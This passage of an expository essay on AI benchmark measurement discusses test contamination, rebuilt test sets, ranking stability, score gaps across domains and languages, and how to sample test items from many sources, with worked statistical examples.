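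Harder pictures explain the pattern better. Recht and colleagues sketch a model in which each picture has a difficulty t and each classifier has a skill s. The classifier is right with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the difficulties themselves follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

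A harder test has a higher μ, which lowers every classifier's accuracy. It can't change their order, because accuracy still rises with s.

Even a one-number version of this model fits the ImageNet results well. It converts each original accuracy to a position on the bell curve, subtracts 0.35 (a value chosen to fit) and converts back:

| Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Accuracy predicted by the shift |
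|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.6% |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 23.2% |

The strongest classifier did slightly worse than predicted and the two weakest slightly better, which is consistent with a little overfitting among the newer ones. Tuning could also have inflated every score by about the same amount. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison couldn't detect such an effect.

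It is less clear why the new photographs were harder. The researchers recorded how many workers agreed that each photograph matched its label, then built three test sets from the same pool. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the set with 93% average agreement, 3.2 points lower on the set with 85%, and 11.8 points lower on the set with 73%. All three sets contained correctly labelled photographs, so the selection rule alone changed accuracy by about 14 points.

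But agreement doesn't account for the drop in the main experiment. That experiment used the 73% set because its agreement was closest to the 71% for the original photographs, so by this measure the new test should have been no harder. Recht and colleagues suspect that small differences in how people judged the photographs caused the drop, but they don't identify which differences mattered.

### Rebuilding a school mathematics test

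Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did the same for GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. For the new test, GSM1k, people wrote 2,108 problems without help from language models. After independent solvers and reviewers had checked the problems and the researchers had matched the size of the answers to GSM8K's, 1,205 remained.

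The researchers checked more carefully than most whether the two tests were equally hard. When they showed people four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.1 old problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.4 new ones. Two early models that couldn't have trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both tests, but models that old solve so few of these problems that this check has little power to detect a difference in difficulty.

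The worst-affected models scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size and release, while leading models such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini showed little or no drop. For a model with 80% accuracy, the margin of error on the difference between the two tests is about 3 points, so a small drop in one model could easily be chance, but a consistent drop across a family is much harder to attribute to chance.

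A model's starting score also affects the size of its drop. On the bell-curve scale, a harder test that took one model from 60% to 54% would take another from 95% to only about 93%. Leading models could seem immune just because they started near the top. The difficulty checks count against this explanation, as do the many weaker models that barely dropped.

Zhang, Da and colleagues think that some models had partly memorised GSM8K, because models that assigned a higher probability to its text tended to show larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. They suggest that the leading models showed little overfitting either because their developers kept test items out of the training data more carefully, or because the models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones. They lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral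 model without signs of overfitting, and it seems unlikely that the company took such care only with its largest model.

Overfitted models could still do mathematics. Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but it solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model with over 25 times as many parameters.

### What practice can hide

A rebuilt test can't show whether a model has specially practiced that type of question, because practice helps equally on old and new items. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) measured the effect of such practice by comparing 56 models, adjusting for the amount of computing used to train each one. Models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU, the set of exam questions, and by 19 points on GSM8K.

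The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions before each test. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved greatly and the newer ones only a little, which erased the newer models' lead. When the researchers trained only some of the older models this way, those models gained a lead of similar size over the other older ones.

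Memorised questions can't explain all of this. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no apparent advantage until the researchers put the questions into MMLU's multiple-choice format. Only the format changed, so the newer models must have been better at handling it.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard such practice as cheating. A tutoring company that needs a model for school mathematics benefits from it. But someone who reads a GSM8K score as evidence of general reasoning will overestimate a well-practised model, and a matching score on GSM1k won't correct the mistake.

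### Questions with dates

A rebuilt test stays fresh only while it stays private. Zhang, Da and colleagues withheld GSM1k but promised to publish it by June 2025. Evaluators can keep a test useful for longer by continually adding questions and recording when each one first appeared. They can then compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end.

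LiveCodeBench does this with problems from programming contests. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live keep adding recent software issues from GitHub, according to the survey of such benchmarks in *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026).

A drop after the cutoff may mean that the model had memorised older questions. The newer questions may also be harder, or the subject itself may have changed. Comparing models with different cutoffs helps to separate these causes. Suppose two models take a tax exam in spring and another in autumn:

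| Model | Training data end | Spring exam | Autumn exam | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | June | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| B | December | 72% | 66% | 6 points |

Both exams appeared before model B's cutoff, so B's 6-point drop suggests that the autumn exam was harder. Model A lost 9 points more than B. It may have memorised spring questions, or the tax rules may have changed over the summer, after its training data ended.

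To find out which, the evaluator can exclude every question whose answer depends on a new rule. If A's extra loss remains, contamination is the likelier cause; if it disappears, the rule changes explain it. For the accountants, contamination would mean that the spring score was never a fair estimate of A's ability. A rule change would mean that the score was fair then but is now out of date, and giving A the new rules might fix the problem.

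This comparison assumes that a harder exam lowers both models' scores by about the same amount. It also assumes that B has had equal exposure to both exams, although websites have had longer to copy the spring one. Cutoffs can also be uncertain, and contest setters sometimes reuse old ideas, so a recent date doesn't guarantee a new question.

Mathematics contests remove one of the three causes, since school mathematics doesn't change from year to year, though the contests still vary in difficulty. Contamination of earlier exams could explain the low AIME scores for 2025 in Microsoft's breakdown, but not the equally unusual scores for 1994, an exam that had been public for decades. The AIME is also short, with 15 questions a year before 2000 and 30 since, so a model with 80% accuracy can easily score 10 points higher in one year than in another by chance.

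Software projects supply far more material. Badertdinov and colleagues started with about 580,000 candidate tasks from GitHub. An AI agent worked out how to install each project, and the pipeline ran its tests before and after the original fix. It repeated these runs three times to find tasks with unstable results, and three language models judged whether each issue was clear enough. About one candidate in 18 passed these checks, leaving 32,079 tasks from 3,617 repositories in 20 programming languages.

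With so much filtering, two batches from different months can differ in difficulty because different projects passed. Developers therefore can't fairly compare one model's score on this month's tasks with a rival's score on last month's, and have to test every model on the same batch.

Badertdinov and colleagues released their tasks mainly as training material. Later tasks from the same kind of pipeline will be new to a model trained on the released ones, so they can still help reveal whether the model memorised fixes. They will be less useful for distinguishing general programming ability from practice at repairing GitHub issues.

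### Why rankings can survive

Classifiers scored more than ten points lower on the rebuilt ImageNet test than on the original, but the original scores were still usually a good guide to choosing a classifier. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that this was common. They trained more than 3,000 image models and compared each one's accuracy on pictures like its training data with its accuracy on pictures that differed in some way.

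In many cases the results fell close to a straight line on the bell-curve scale. R², a measure of fit that is 1 if the old accuracies predict the new ones perfectly, was 0.997 for another rebuilt version of CIFAR-10. It was 0.984 for a test in which models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 classified images from 2016 to 2018. The world had changed in the meantime and accuracy fell, but models that did well on the earlier images also did well on the later ones.

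There were clear exceptions. In a test of detecting tumours in tissue samples, models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of chance, to 95% on samples from a new hospital. Adding one kind of random noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures lowered R² to 0.44.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that when data contains both wrong labels and irrelevant features that a model can pick up, models that do better on familiar data may even do worse on new data.

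The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks by citing cases where rankings do hold up. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt, who has written a new book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts most of the usual criticisms. According to statistical theory, test sets should be locked away, but researchers put them online and competed on them for years, and the field still made progress.

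Hardt explains that accuracy figures rarely carry over from one dataset to another, while model rankings often do. Rankings on CIFAR-10 largely agree with rankings on ImageNet, which agree with rankings on many other image datasets, including the deliberately different ImageNot. Hardt therefore considers rankings, rather than scores, the main scientific product of benchmarks.

For ImageNot, researchers trained each type of network from scratch on the new dataset, so the result shows only that the better learning methods stayed better when all of them had the same data. It may not apply to buyers of language models, who choose among finished products trained on different, mostly secret data.

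Hardt agrees that this weakens the defence for language models, and describes another problem with leaderboards that combine many tasks. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank on two tasks. Model A comes first and B second on one task, and the order is reversed on the other, so they tie. A weak model then joins, placing between A and B on the first task and last on the second. B's average rank worsens from 1.5 to 2 while A's stays at 1.5, so A now leads, although neither model has changed.

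In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo calls a benchmark a compass if it ranks models correctly and a certificate if it establishes whether a model is good enough to use. A developer misled by a wrong ranking wastes some training time, but when a regulator relies on a wrong score as a certificate, the public suffers the consequences. Koyejo also points out that a ranking that holds up on a fresh, harder test may not hold up under contamination, saturation or unequal preparation.

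### Models trained on different data

Miller and colleagues found that a difference in training data can break the pattern. They trained most of their models for a task on the same pictures, but trained some on ImageNet first. Those models stayed on the same line as the others for satellite images but followed a different one for photographs from wildlife cameras. Two models with equal scores on familiar cameras could therefore score differently on new ones, depending on their earlier training data.

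Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tested 61 language models on Wikipedia pages, research papers and posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, all from 2025. The models had all come out earlier, so none could have trained on these texts. The researchers ranked the models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and compared this ranking with the rankings from 24 benchmarks.

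The average agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.48, which means the two kinds of ranking put about 74% of pairs of models in the same order. After every model had trained on the relevant practice material, tau rose to 0.74, and the share of pairs in the same order rose to about 87%. The improvement suggests that unequal preparation had distorted many of the original rankings. Perfect agreement was unlikely in any case, because predicting text is a different task from answering questions.

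Model rankings can disagree even between benchmarks on similar subjects. The rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, had a tau of 0.55 with the models as released and 0.84 after equal preparation. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement in agreement on the same two benchmarks, using a method that needs no separate training set. The argument for trusting rankings therefore holds best when models have had similar preparation.

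### Close scores

A high R² is weak evidence that models with similar scores will keep their order on a new test. Recht and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers ranged from 35% to 83% accuracy in the table above, and models that far apart stay in order even if the relationship between old and new scores is rough. Near the top, PNASNet fell from first place to third on the new photographs, and a model that had been 0.4 points behind it in fourth place rose to first, although both scored 72.2% on the new photographs after rounding.

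The better of two models is more likely to win on fresh questions when its true lead is larger and the test has more questions. The table below gives its chance of winning on a new test, counting a tie as half a win. It assumes that exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the questions.

| New questions | True lead of 2 points | True lead of 5 points | True lead of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
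| 30 | 60% | 73% | 90% |
| 100 | 67% | 87% | 99% |
| 500 | 84% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 1,000 | 92% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

When the true lead is 2 points, a 30-question test identifies the better model only slightly more often than a coin toss would. The lead on an old leaderboard is also a noisy estimate, and picking the top model tends to exaggerate it, so a published 5-point lead from a small test deserves less confidence than the middle column suggests.

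*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found a similar difference between clear leads and near-ties. Its method uses a model's scores on some benchmarks to predict its scores on others it hasn't been tested on. The predictions gave the correct order 92.1% of the time for models at least five points apart, but did worse when the comparison included near-ties.

Adding more questions can't fix a ranking that depends on how the questions are written. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) tested models that turn texts into lists of numbers so that programs can compare their meaning. It transformed existing test texts, for example by expanding or summarising them, and compared the models' rankings before and after. On English data, tau averaged 0.555, so about 22% of model pairs switched order. Rankings agreed more closely across repeats of the same transformation, so randomness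 in the rewriting wasn't the main cause of the changes.

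## Comparisons across domains and languages

An evaluator needs two tests that differ only in domain or only in language to measure how that difference affects scores, and few such pairs exist.

### One reading test, four kinds of text

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) used SQuAD in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. SQuAD is a reading test in which a model must pick out the words in a Wikipedia paragraph that answer a question. The F1 score measures the overlap between the model's words and a reference answer, with 100 for a perfect match.

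The researchers followed the original procedure to build four new test sets. Online workers wrote and answered the questions under nearly the same instructions, with passages of similar length. One set used new Wikipedia paragraphs, and the other three used New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. The new Wikipedia set shows how much scores change on new questions about the same kind of text. Subtracting that change from the drops on the other three sets leaves the part due to the new kind of text.

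The researchers tested more than 100 models. They also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500. The table shows how many F1 points models and people lost compared with the original test.

| New test set | Models' average drop | People's drop | Models' drop beyond new Wikipedia | People's drop beyond new Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | – | – |
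| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 2.3 | −2.6 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 12.5 | 0.2 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 15.9 | 0.3 |

Models' scores fell no more than people's on new Wikipedia questions, so years of competition on SQuAD had not visibly inflated the scores. On Amazon reviews, models' scores fell another 16 points, while people's barely changed. The reviews were therefore not much harder for a careful reader, although researchers who know a test's format well do better than typical readers.

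The small differences in the table are less reliable than the large ones. The new Wikipedia set has 7,938 questions but only 48 articles, or about 165 questions per article. The typical margin of error of ±0.6 points is about what 7,938 independent questions would give, so it is probably too narrow for questions drawn from so few articles. A difference of one or two points could simply reflect which articles the researchers sampled.

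Miller and colleagues also checked whether scores dropped because the new sets contained more questions of the kinds that models find hard. Reweighting the scores by answer type, or by how far the question's grammar differed from the passage's, explained only a small part of the drops, and reweighting by the kind of reasoning required explained almost none. Nearly all of the gap therefore came from lower scores on the same kinds of questions, at least for the groupings they tried.

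The average drop does not reliably predict how much any one model will lose. On Amazon reviews, the model that ranked second on the original test lost 9.2 points, while one near the bottom lost 21.0. On New York Times articles, the top model, XLNet, lost nearly 10 points, but a BERT model with a similar original score lost about 2.

These models had learned the task from SQuAD's training questions, which were all based on Wikipedia text. A few models trained on six question-answering datasets did better on Reddit and Amazon, but many others did not. Current language models learn from far more varied text, so we can't tell from the 2020 figures how much their scores would drop. The study's design is still worth copying.

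### Software and computer use

To compare domains, METR measures tasks by how long they take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes. In computer use, where a model operates a desktop or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. Computer-use horizons were growing at a similar rate but lagged by about two years.

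The estimate for computer use is rough because METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, the main benchmark in that domain, and had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It used the rate from its software tasks, where each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

The gap has since closed on OSWorld, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a verified version of the benchmark, while people completed 72% of the tasks in the original study. XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) presents 108 longer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts and emails, with a median length of 1.6 hours. The same model completed 20.6% of them (95% Wilson interval: about 14% to 29%), though it earned 54.8% of the available partial credit.

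METR's assumption makes these two scores easier to reconcile. Suppose every old task takes 2 minutes and every new one takes 96. A score of 83.5% means the odds of success are about 5 to 1. Task length must double 2.7 times to bring those odds down to even, which gives a horizon of about 13 minutes. A score of 20.6% means the odds are nearly 4 to 1 against success. To bring those odds up to even, the 96 minutes must be halved 2.2 times, which gives a horizon of about 20 minutes. The two results are therefore roughly what one model would get on short and long tasks. Length may not be the whole explanation, since the new tasks also include messages that arrive midway and change what the agent must do. *OSWORLD 2.0* also reports that some tasks people find easy remain hard for agents.

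By this crude conversion, computer-use horizons grew from one or two minutes in early 2025 to 13–20 minutes by mid-2026. Software horizons also grew, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If the best models are near that limit, software horizons are still about 50 times as long as computer-use horizons, so the ratio has not clearly fallen.

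More recent models do considerably better at computer use. Steel.dev, which tracks AI agents' scores, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% full completion on OSWorld 2.0, about twice Opus 4.8's 20.6%, though Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but that is a partial-credit score on a subset of the tasks, so the closest earlier figure is Opus 4.8's partial-credit score of 54.8%.

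A ratio of horizons is also a doubtful measure of how far apart two domains are. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 software tasks. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If computer use follows the same pattern, its rapid early growth came in the range where horizons are easier to extend, and the conversion above is even rougher.

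Another extension of OSWorld, *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), has longer tasks and adds rarer applications and less common versions of Linux. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on it, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The tasks also require an average of 3.45 applications instead of 1.34 and have more steps that depend on one another, so the 7.7-point drop doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar software.

### The same job in another programming language

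Badertdinov and colleagues tested seven models on 300 tasks from their collection of GitHub issues, with 60 randomly chosen tasks in each of five programming languages. Each model attempted every task three times. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall results:

| Language | Average success rate | 95% interval | Solved at least once in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 36.1% | 24.0% to 48.3% | 36.7% |
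| Rust | 28.9% | 18.4% to 39.4% | 38.3% |
| JavaScript | 26.7% | 16.0% to 37.3% | 31.7% |
| Scala | 19.4% | 11.0% to 27.9% | 31.7% |
| Go | 15.0% | 7.3% to 22.7% | 25.0% |

The 21-point gap between Python and Go has a 95% interval of about 7 to 35 points. Correcting for the fact that this is the largest of the ten gaps between pairs of languages widens the interval to about 0.5 to 42 points. The gap is probably not due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain. If a model gets credit for solving a task in any of three attempts, the gap shrinks to 12 points and Rust has a higher score than Python.

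Even a precisely measured gap would not show that Opus 4.5 writes worse Go than Python, because the tasks in the two languages come from different projects and concern different problems. Six of the seven models did worse on Go, which suggests that the 60 Go tasks they all attempted were harder, but does not show whether the language was the reason.

Faulty tasks are one possible reason that scores differ between languages. Badertdinov and colleagues had a language model flag tasks with problems such as tests that require a name the issue doesn't mention. With three attempts per task, Google's Gemini solved 34% of a sample of unflagged tasks and 4% of a sample of flagged ones. At those rates, it would solve 28% of tasks in a language where a fifth were flagged and 16% in one where three-fifths were, a 12-point gap without any difference in programming skill. The pipeline's filter for unclear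 issues could contribute to such an imbalance, because the researchers checked it only against human ratings of Python tasks.

### When scoring and translation create a gap

Human languages allow a better comparison because the same question can be translated into each one. For MGSM, professional translators put 250 of GSM8K's school mathematics problems into ten other languages. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, tested 11 models on MGSM with a publicly available scoring script. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English, 80.0% in French and 95.2% in Swahili, even though far less Swahili text than French exists for a model to learn from.

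Much of the French gap came from the script. It deleted commas and treated full stops as decimal points, so it read "2.000", which can mean two thousand in French, as 2. A more tolerant script raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points. Models also sometimes answered Bengali questions in Bengali numerals, which the script did not match to the answer key. This was the main reason Gemma 3 27B scored just 45.2% in Bengali, compared with 91.2% after all the corrections.

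The translations had errors too. In one English problem, the question is how many girls are not in the scouts, but in the German version it is how many are. In another, "5 less" became "5 times less". Correcting the questions raised GPT-5's French score by a further 8.4 points, to 98.4%. The researchers also clarified 22 of the English questions, and the English score rose to 99.6%. Altogether, the changes reduced the gap between English and French from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions.

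On the corrected test, the gap between the best and worst languages shrank to at most 2 points for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Weaker models still had large gaps. GPT OSS 20B, OpenAI's small open-weight model, scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili.

Peter and colleagues' method for finding translation errors favours strong models. When most strong models failed a translated question, Gemini 2.5 Pro translated it again, and the researchers checked whether models could now solve it. If not, they repeated the process or, if they judged the original question ambiguous, reworded it. This repairs bad translations, but it can also replace a sound translation that models find hard. It also misses errors that don't stop models from guessing the right answer, such as a "Tuesday" that became "Thursday", which the researchers found only by reading the questions. The improvement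 from better scoring doesn't have this problem, because the scoring changes didn't alter the questions.

The corrected test is also close to saturated, so harder problems might separate the languages again, even for the strongest models.

### Who translated the test

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, found that the choice of translator can hide a gap as well. They tested 25 decision models, which are language models tuned to give a probability for each of several options. Software then acts on those probabilities, for example to block a harmful request. The tests covered 14 languages, and the researchers compared each language with English on matching items. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average outside English (95% interval: 3.0 to 4.0), but the drop depended on where the translations came from:

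| Source of the non-English items | Share of items | Change in accuracy from English |
|---|---|---|
| Human translators or authors | 64% | −4.1 points |
| Machine translation by the benchmarks' makers | 15% | −5.3 points |
| Translation by a language model for this study | 21% | −0.6 points |

These rows can't isolate the effect of the translator, because they cover different tasks and languages. Humans translated most of the Swahili toxicity items, for instance, while a language model translated the Tamil ones. Du and colleagues therefore ran a paired control on two benchmarks that already had human translations. Belebele consists of multiple-choice questions about passages, and XNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The researchers had a language model translate 100 English items from each benchmark. All 25 models then answered every item in English,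 in the human translation and in the machine translation. The questions stayed the same, so only the wording could change the score.

| Benchmark | English | Human translation | Language model's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele (13 languages) | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| XNLI (10 languages) | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |

The new translations cut the gap with English from 4.7 points to 1.1 on Belebele, and from 10.0 to 4.1 on XNLI. Models scored higher on the new translations in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, and 12 of the differences were statistically significant. The 23 results are not independent, because all the languages in a benchmark share the same English items. The control used one machine translator, so the size of the effect may differ with other translators.

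Du and colleagues conclude that test sets translated by a language model understate the gap, plausibly because such translations stay close to the English and are easier for models to read. The MGSM corrections suggest that the human translations may instead contain errors that inflate the gap. The paired control shows that wording matters, but not which version is closer to what a Tamil speaker would write. Native speakers could help settle this by answering both versions. If they also made more mistakes on the human translations, those translations would probably be at fault.

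However, translation can't explain the whole gap. On the same Tamil items, the eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points, while the other 17 models lost between 2.9 and 5.7. Poor wording may affect some models more than others, but it is unlikely to divide them so cleanly by base model. Qwen3.8 already had this weakness before anyone tuned it for decisions. In German, Spanish and Malay, no group of models lost more than 2.2 points on average.

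The average gap also depends on which tasks are included. Accuracy fell by 9.8 points on XNLI but by only 0.1 on sorting texts by topic, so an evaluator could report almost any average gap in that range by changing the mix of tasks.

A user may not notice the loss, because the models' confidence fell only about half as much as their accuracy. Suppose the accountants check only the answers below a confidence threshold, chosen so that 95% of the unchecked English answers are right. In the study, with a threshold set this way, only 90.0% of the unchecked Tamil answers were right, so the error rate among unchecked answers was twice as high as in English.

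### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing languages fairly requires parallel items, meaning the same questions in each language. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) used MMLU-Pro for English and IndicMMLU-Pro for four Indian languages. Despite the benchmarks' similar names, the items drawn from them are not translations of each other, so the researchers do not attribute differences in score to language.

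Parallel items also allow a paired comparison, which needs fewer questions. Suppose a model scores 90% in English and 86% in Tamil, and gets only one of the two versions right on 10% of the questions. About 240 parallel questions are enough for the 95% confidence interval around that 4-point gap to exclude zero. An unpaired comparison, with unrelated questions, needs about 500 in each language.

Most parallel tests start from English questions, so they leave out much of what speakers of other languages would ask. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) instead collects 2,610 questions about local customs, rules and daily life in 14 languages. The best setup tested, a Gemini model with web search, scored 44.5%. Such a test is useful for judging local knowledge, but a difference between its Thai and German scores may only mean that one set of questions is harder.

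Parallel test items are rarely possible across domains, because a question about an Amazon review has no equivalent in a newspaper article. Evaluators need another way to match difficulty. It helps to build both tests with the same procedure and check that people do about equally well on them. Matching tasks by how long they take people is less reliable, since tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

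Someone also has to check the questions, the answer key and the scoring script in every language. Checking only the items that models fail tends to raise scores, because it misses errors that help a model.

A human baseline is easier to obtain for domains than for languages. The same researchers could read all four kinds of text in the SQuAD study, but few people can take a test in 14 languages. Evaluators need separate groups of readers for different languages, with similar education and practice, or differences between the groups will affect the baseline scores. Without any baseline, a 5-point drop in Tamil could mean that the model reads Tamil badly or that the Tamil questions are harder to understand.

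## Sampling from many sources

When a model's accuracy differs between exam boards, websites or software projects, a score from a few of them depends heavily on which ones the benchmark's makers picked. Taking items from many sources reduces that dependence. The score won't necessarily fall, since the original sources may have been harder than average.

### The procedure

Suppose the accounting firm decides to build its own test. It first defines the target population, such as all the tax enquiries clients sent last year. It then lists the sources of those enquiries, its branch offices. Working from a full list keeps the firm from using only the offices whose records are easiest to get.

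Next, the firm caps the number of items from each office so the largest can't dominate the test. Within each office, it uses stratified sampling, sorting enquiries into groups, such as personal and business tax, and drawing some at random from each. Bean and colleagues recommend random or stratified sampling, and argue that a small, well-sampled test can be more valid than a larger one.

The firm also removes duplicates, such as a standard question that one client sent to three offices, and draws new questions to replace them. Otherwise, a model that answers the repeated question correctly would get credit for it three times.

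Finally, because of the cap, the firm has to weight the results to match the target population. If the largest office handles 30% of enquiries but supplies only 5% of the test, its results should count for 30% of the score.

### One set of results, three scores

Suppose a firm with three offices skipped the cap and got these results:

| Office | Items in the test | Model's accuracy | Share of all enquiries |
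|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 90% | 20% |
| B | 100 | 70% | 50% |
| C | 100 | 50% | 30% |

Weighting every item equally produces a score of 78%, because office A supplies most of the items. Weighting every office equally produces 70%. Weighting each office by its share of enquiries produces 68%, which is the best estimate of how the model would do on the firm's actual work. Weighting offices equally would make more sense if the firm wanted to predict accuracy at an office it hasn't opened yet.

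Weighting reduces precision here too. Office B's 100 items now determine half of the result, so the standard error is 2.8 points, up from 1.7 with equal weight per item.

### More sources or more items

The three offices above are all the firm has, so sampling error comes only from the choice of items. More often, the sources are themselves a sample, as when a benchmark uses a few software projects to represent all software projects.

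Let B be the variance of a model's true accuracy between sources, and W the average variance of item scores within a source. If makers draw K sources at random, the average of their true accuracies has a variance of B/K. Drawing n items from those sources, in equal numbers, adds a variance of W/n. The standard error of the score is therefore about

√(B/K + W/n)

A model with an overall accuracy of 80% could have B = 0.01 and W = 0.15. Its accuracy would then vary between sources with a standard deviation of 10 points.

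| Sources (K) | Items (n) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 500 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 5,000 | 2.9 |
| 24 | 500 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 500 | 2.0 |
| 366 | 500 | 1.8 |
| 366 | 5,000 | 0.8 |

With 12 sources and 500 items, doubling the number of sources reduces error more than collecting ten times as many items. With 366 sources, nearly all the remaining error comes from the limited number of items, so adding sources would reduce it only slightly.

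If the sources differ in size, the sum of their squared shares replaces 1/K. With shares as uneven as those in SWE-bench Verified, 12 sources and 500 items give a standard error of 5.4 points, compared with 3.4 if the shares were equal. Capping the number of items from the largest sources can therefore improve precision without adding new sources.

The best balance also depends on cost. If adding a source costs c and adding an item costs d, the number of items per source that gives the smallest error for a fixed budget is

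√((c/d) × (W/B))

Suppose a new source costs as much as ten items. With the values above, the best number of items per source is √(10 × 15), or about 12. A budget equal to the cost of 1,000 items then covers 45 sources with 12 items each, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points. The same budget would give a standard error of 3.6 points with 9 sources of 100 items each, or 4.2 points with 90 sources of one item each.

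The four SQuAD-style reading tests that Miller, Krauth and colleagues built show how much the source of a text can affect scores outside programming. With each source weighted equally, models score an average of 9.2 points lower than on the original test. The four drops have a standard deviation of 7.7 points, so if the sources were random draws from many kinds of text, the average would have a standard error of about 3.9 points. The researchers chose the sources deliberately, so that figure is only a rough guide.

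### Building hundreds of test environments

In software benchmarks, a new source is expensive because someone has to get an old version of the project running before its tests can judge a fix. The project may need particular versions of dozens of other programs. Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev (2025), in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks*, automated this work with a system called SetUpAgent, which has three phases:

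1. **Extraction.** A language model reads the project's instructions, configuration files and, in some runs, linked web pages, and picks out the commands for installing the project and running its tests. The system blocks any Python package released after the issue appeared, because newer packages might not work with the old code.
2. **Improvement.** The system runs the commands in a clean container, an isolated environment with its own software. If something fails, the language model reads the error messages and revises the commands, for up to four rounds.
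3. **Validation.** The language model judges whether the installation worked, and the system accepts it only if at least 95% of the project's tests pass.

The system tried 154 projects in 76 minutes, or about 30 seconds each. By contrast, *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that setting up environments by hand for SWE-Gym, an earlier collection of tasks from 11 repositories, took more than 200 hours. When adding a source takes this much less time, the allocation formula gives more sources with fewer items from each.

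Vergopoulos and colleagues used the system to build two benchmarks like SWE-bench. For SWEE-Bench, they started from the 8,000 most downloaded packages in Python's public package index and took up to ten suitable pull requests from each project. They kept a task only if at least one test failed before the original fix and passed after it. This left 885 tasks from 366 repositories.

SWA-Bench covers applications, which people use directly, whereas SWE-bench covers libraries, which programmers build into other software. SWA-Bench was built by merging two lists of Python applications, removing duplicates and taking up to 50 pull requests from each project. The final set has 535 tasks from 44 repositories.

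SWEE-Bench's cap of ten tasks per repository limits how unevenly its 885 tasks can be spread across 366 repositories. Even the most uneven split possible is equivalent to drawing equally from about 129 repositories.

### What happened to the scores

Vergopoulos and colleagues ran the AutoCodeRover scaffold with three models on all of SWA-Bench and on a random sample of 535 tasks from each of the other two benchmarks. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

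| Model | SWE-bench | SWEE-Bench | SWA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 15.1% | 10.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6% | 12.9% | 10.8% |
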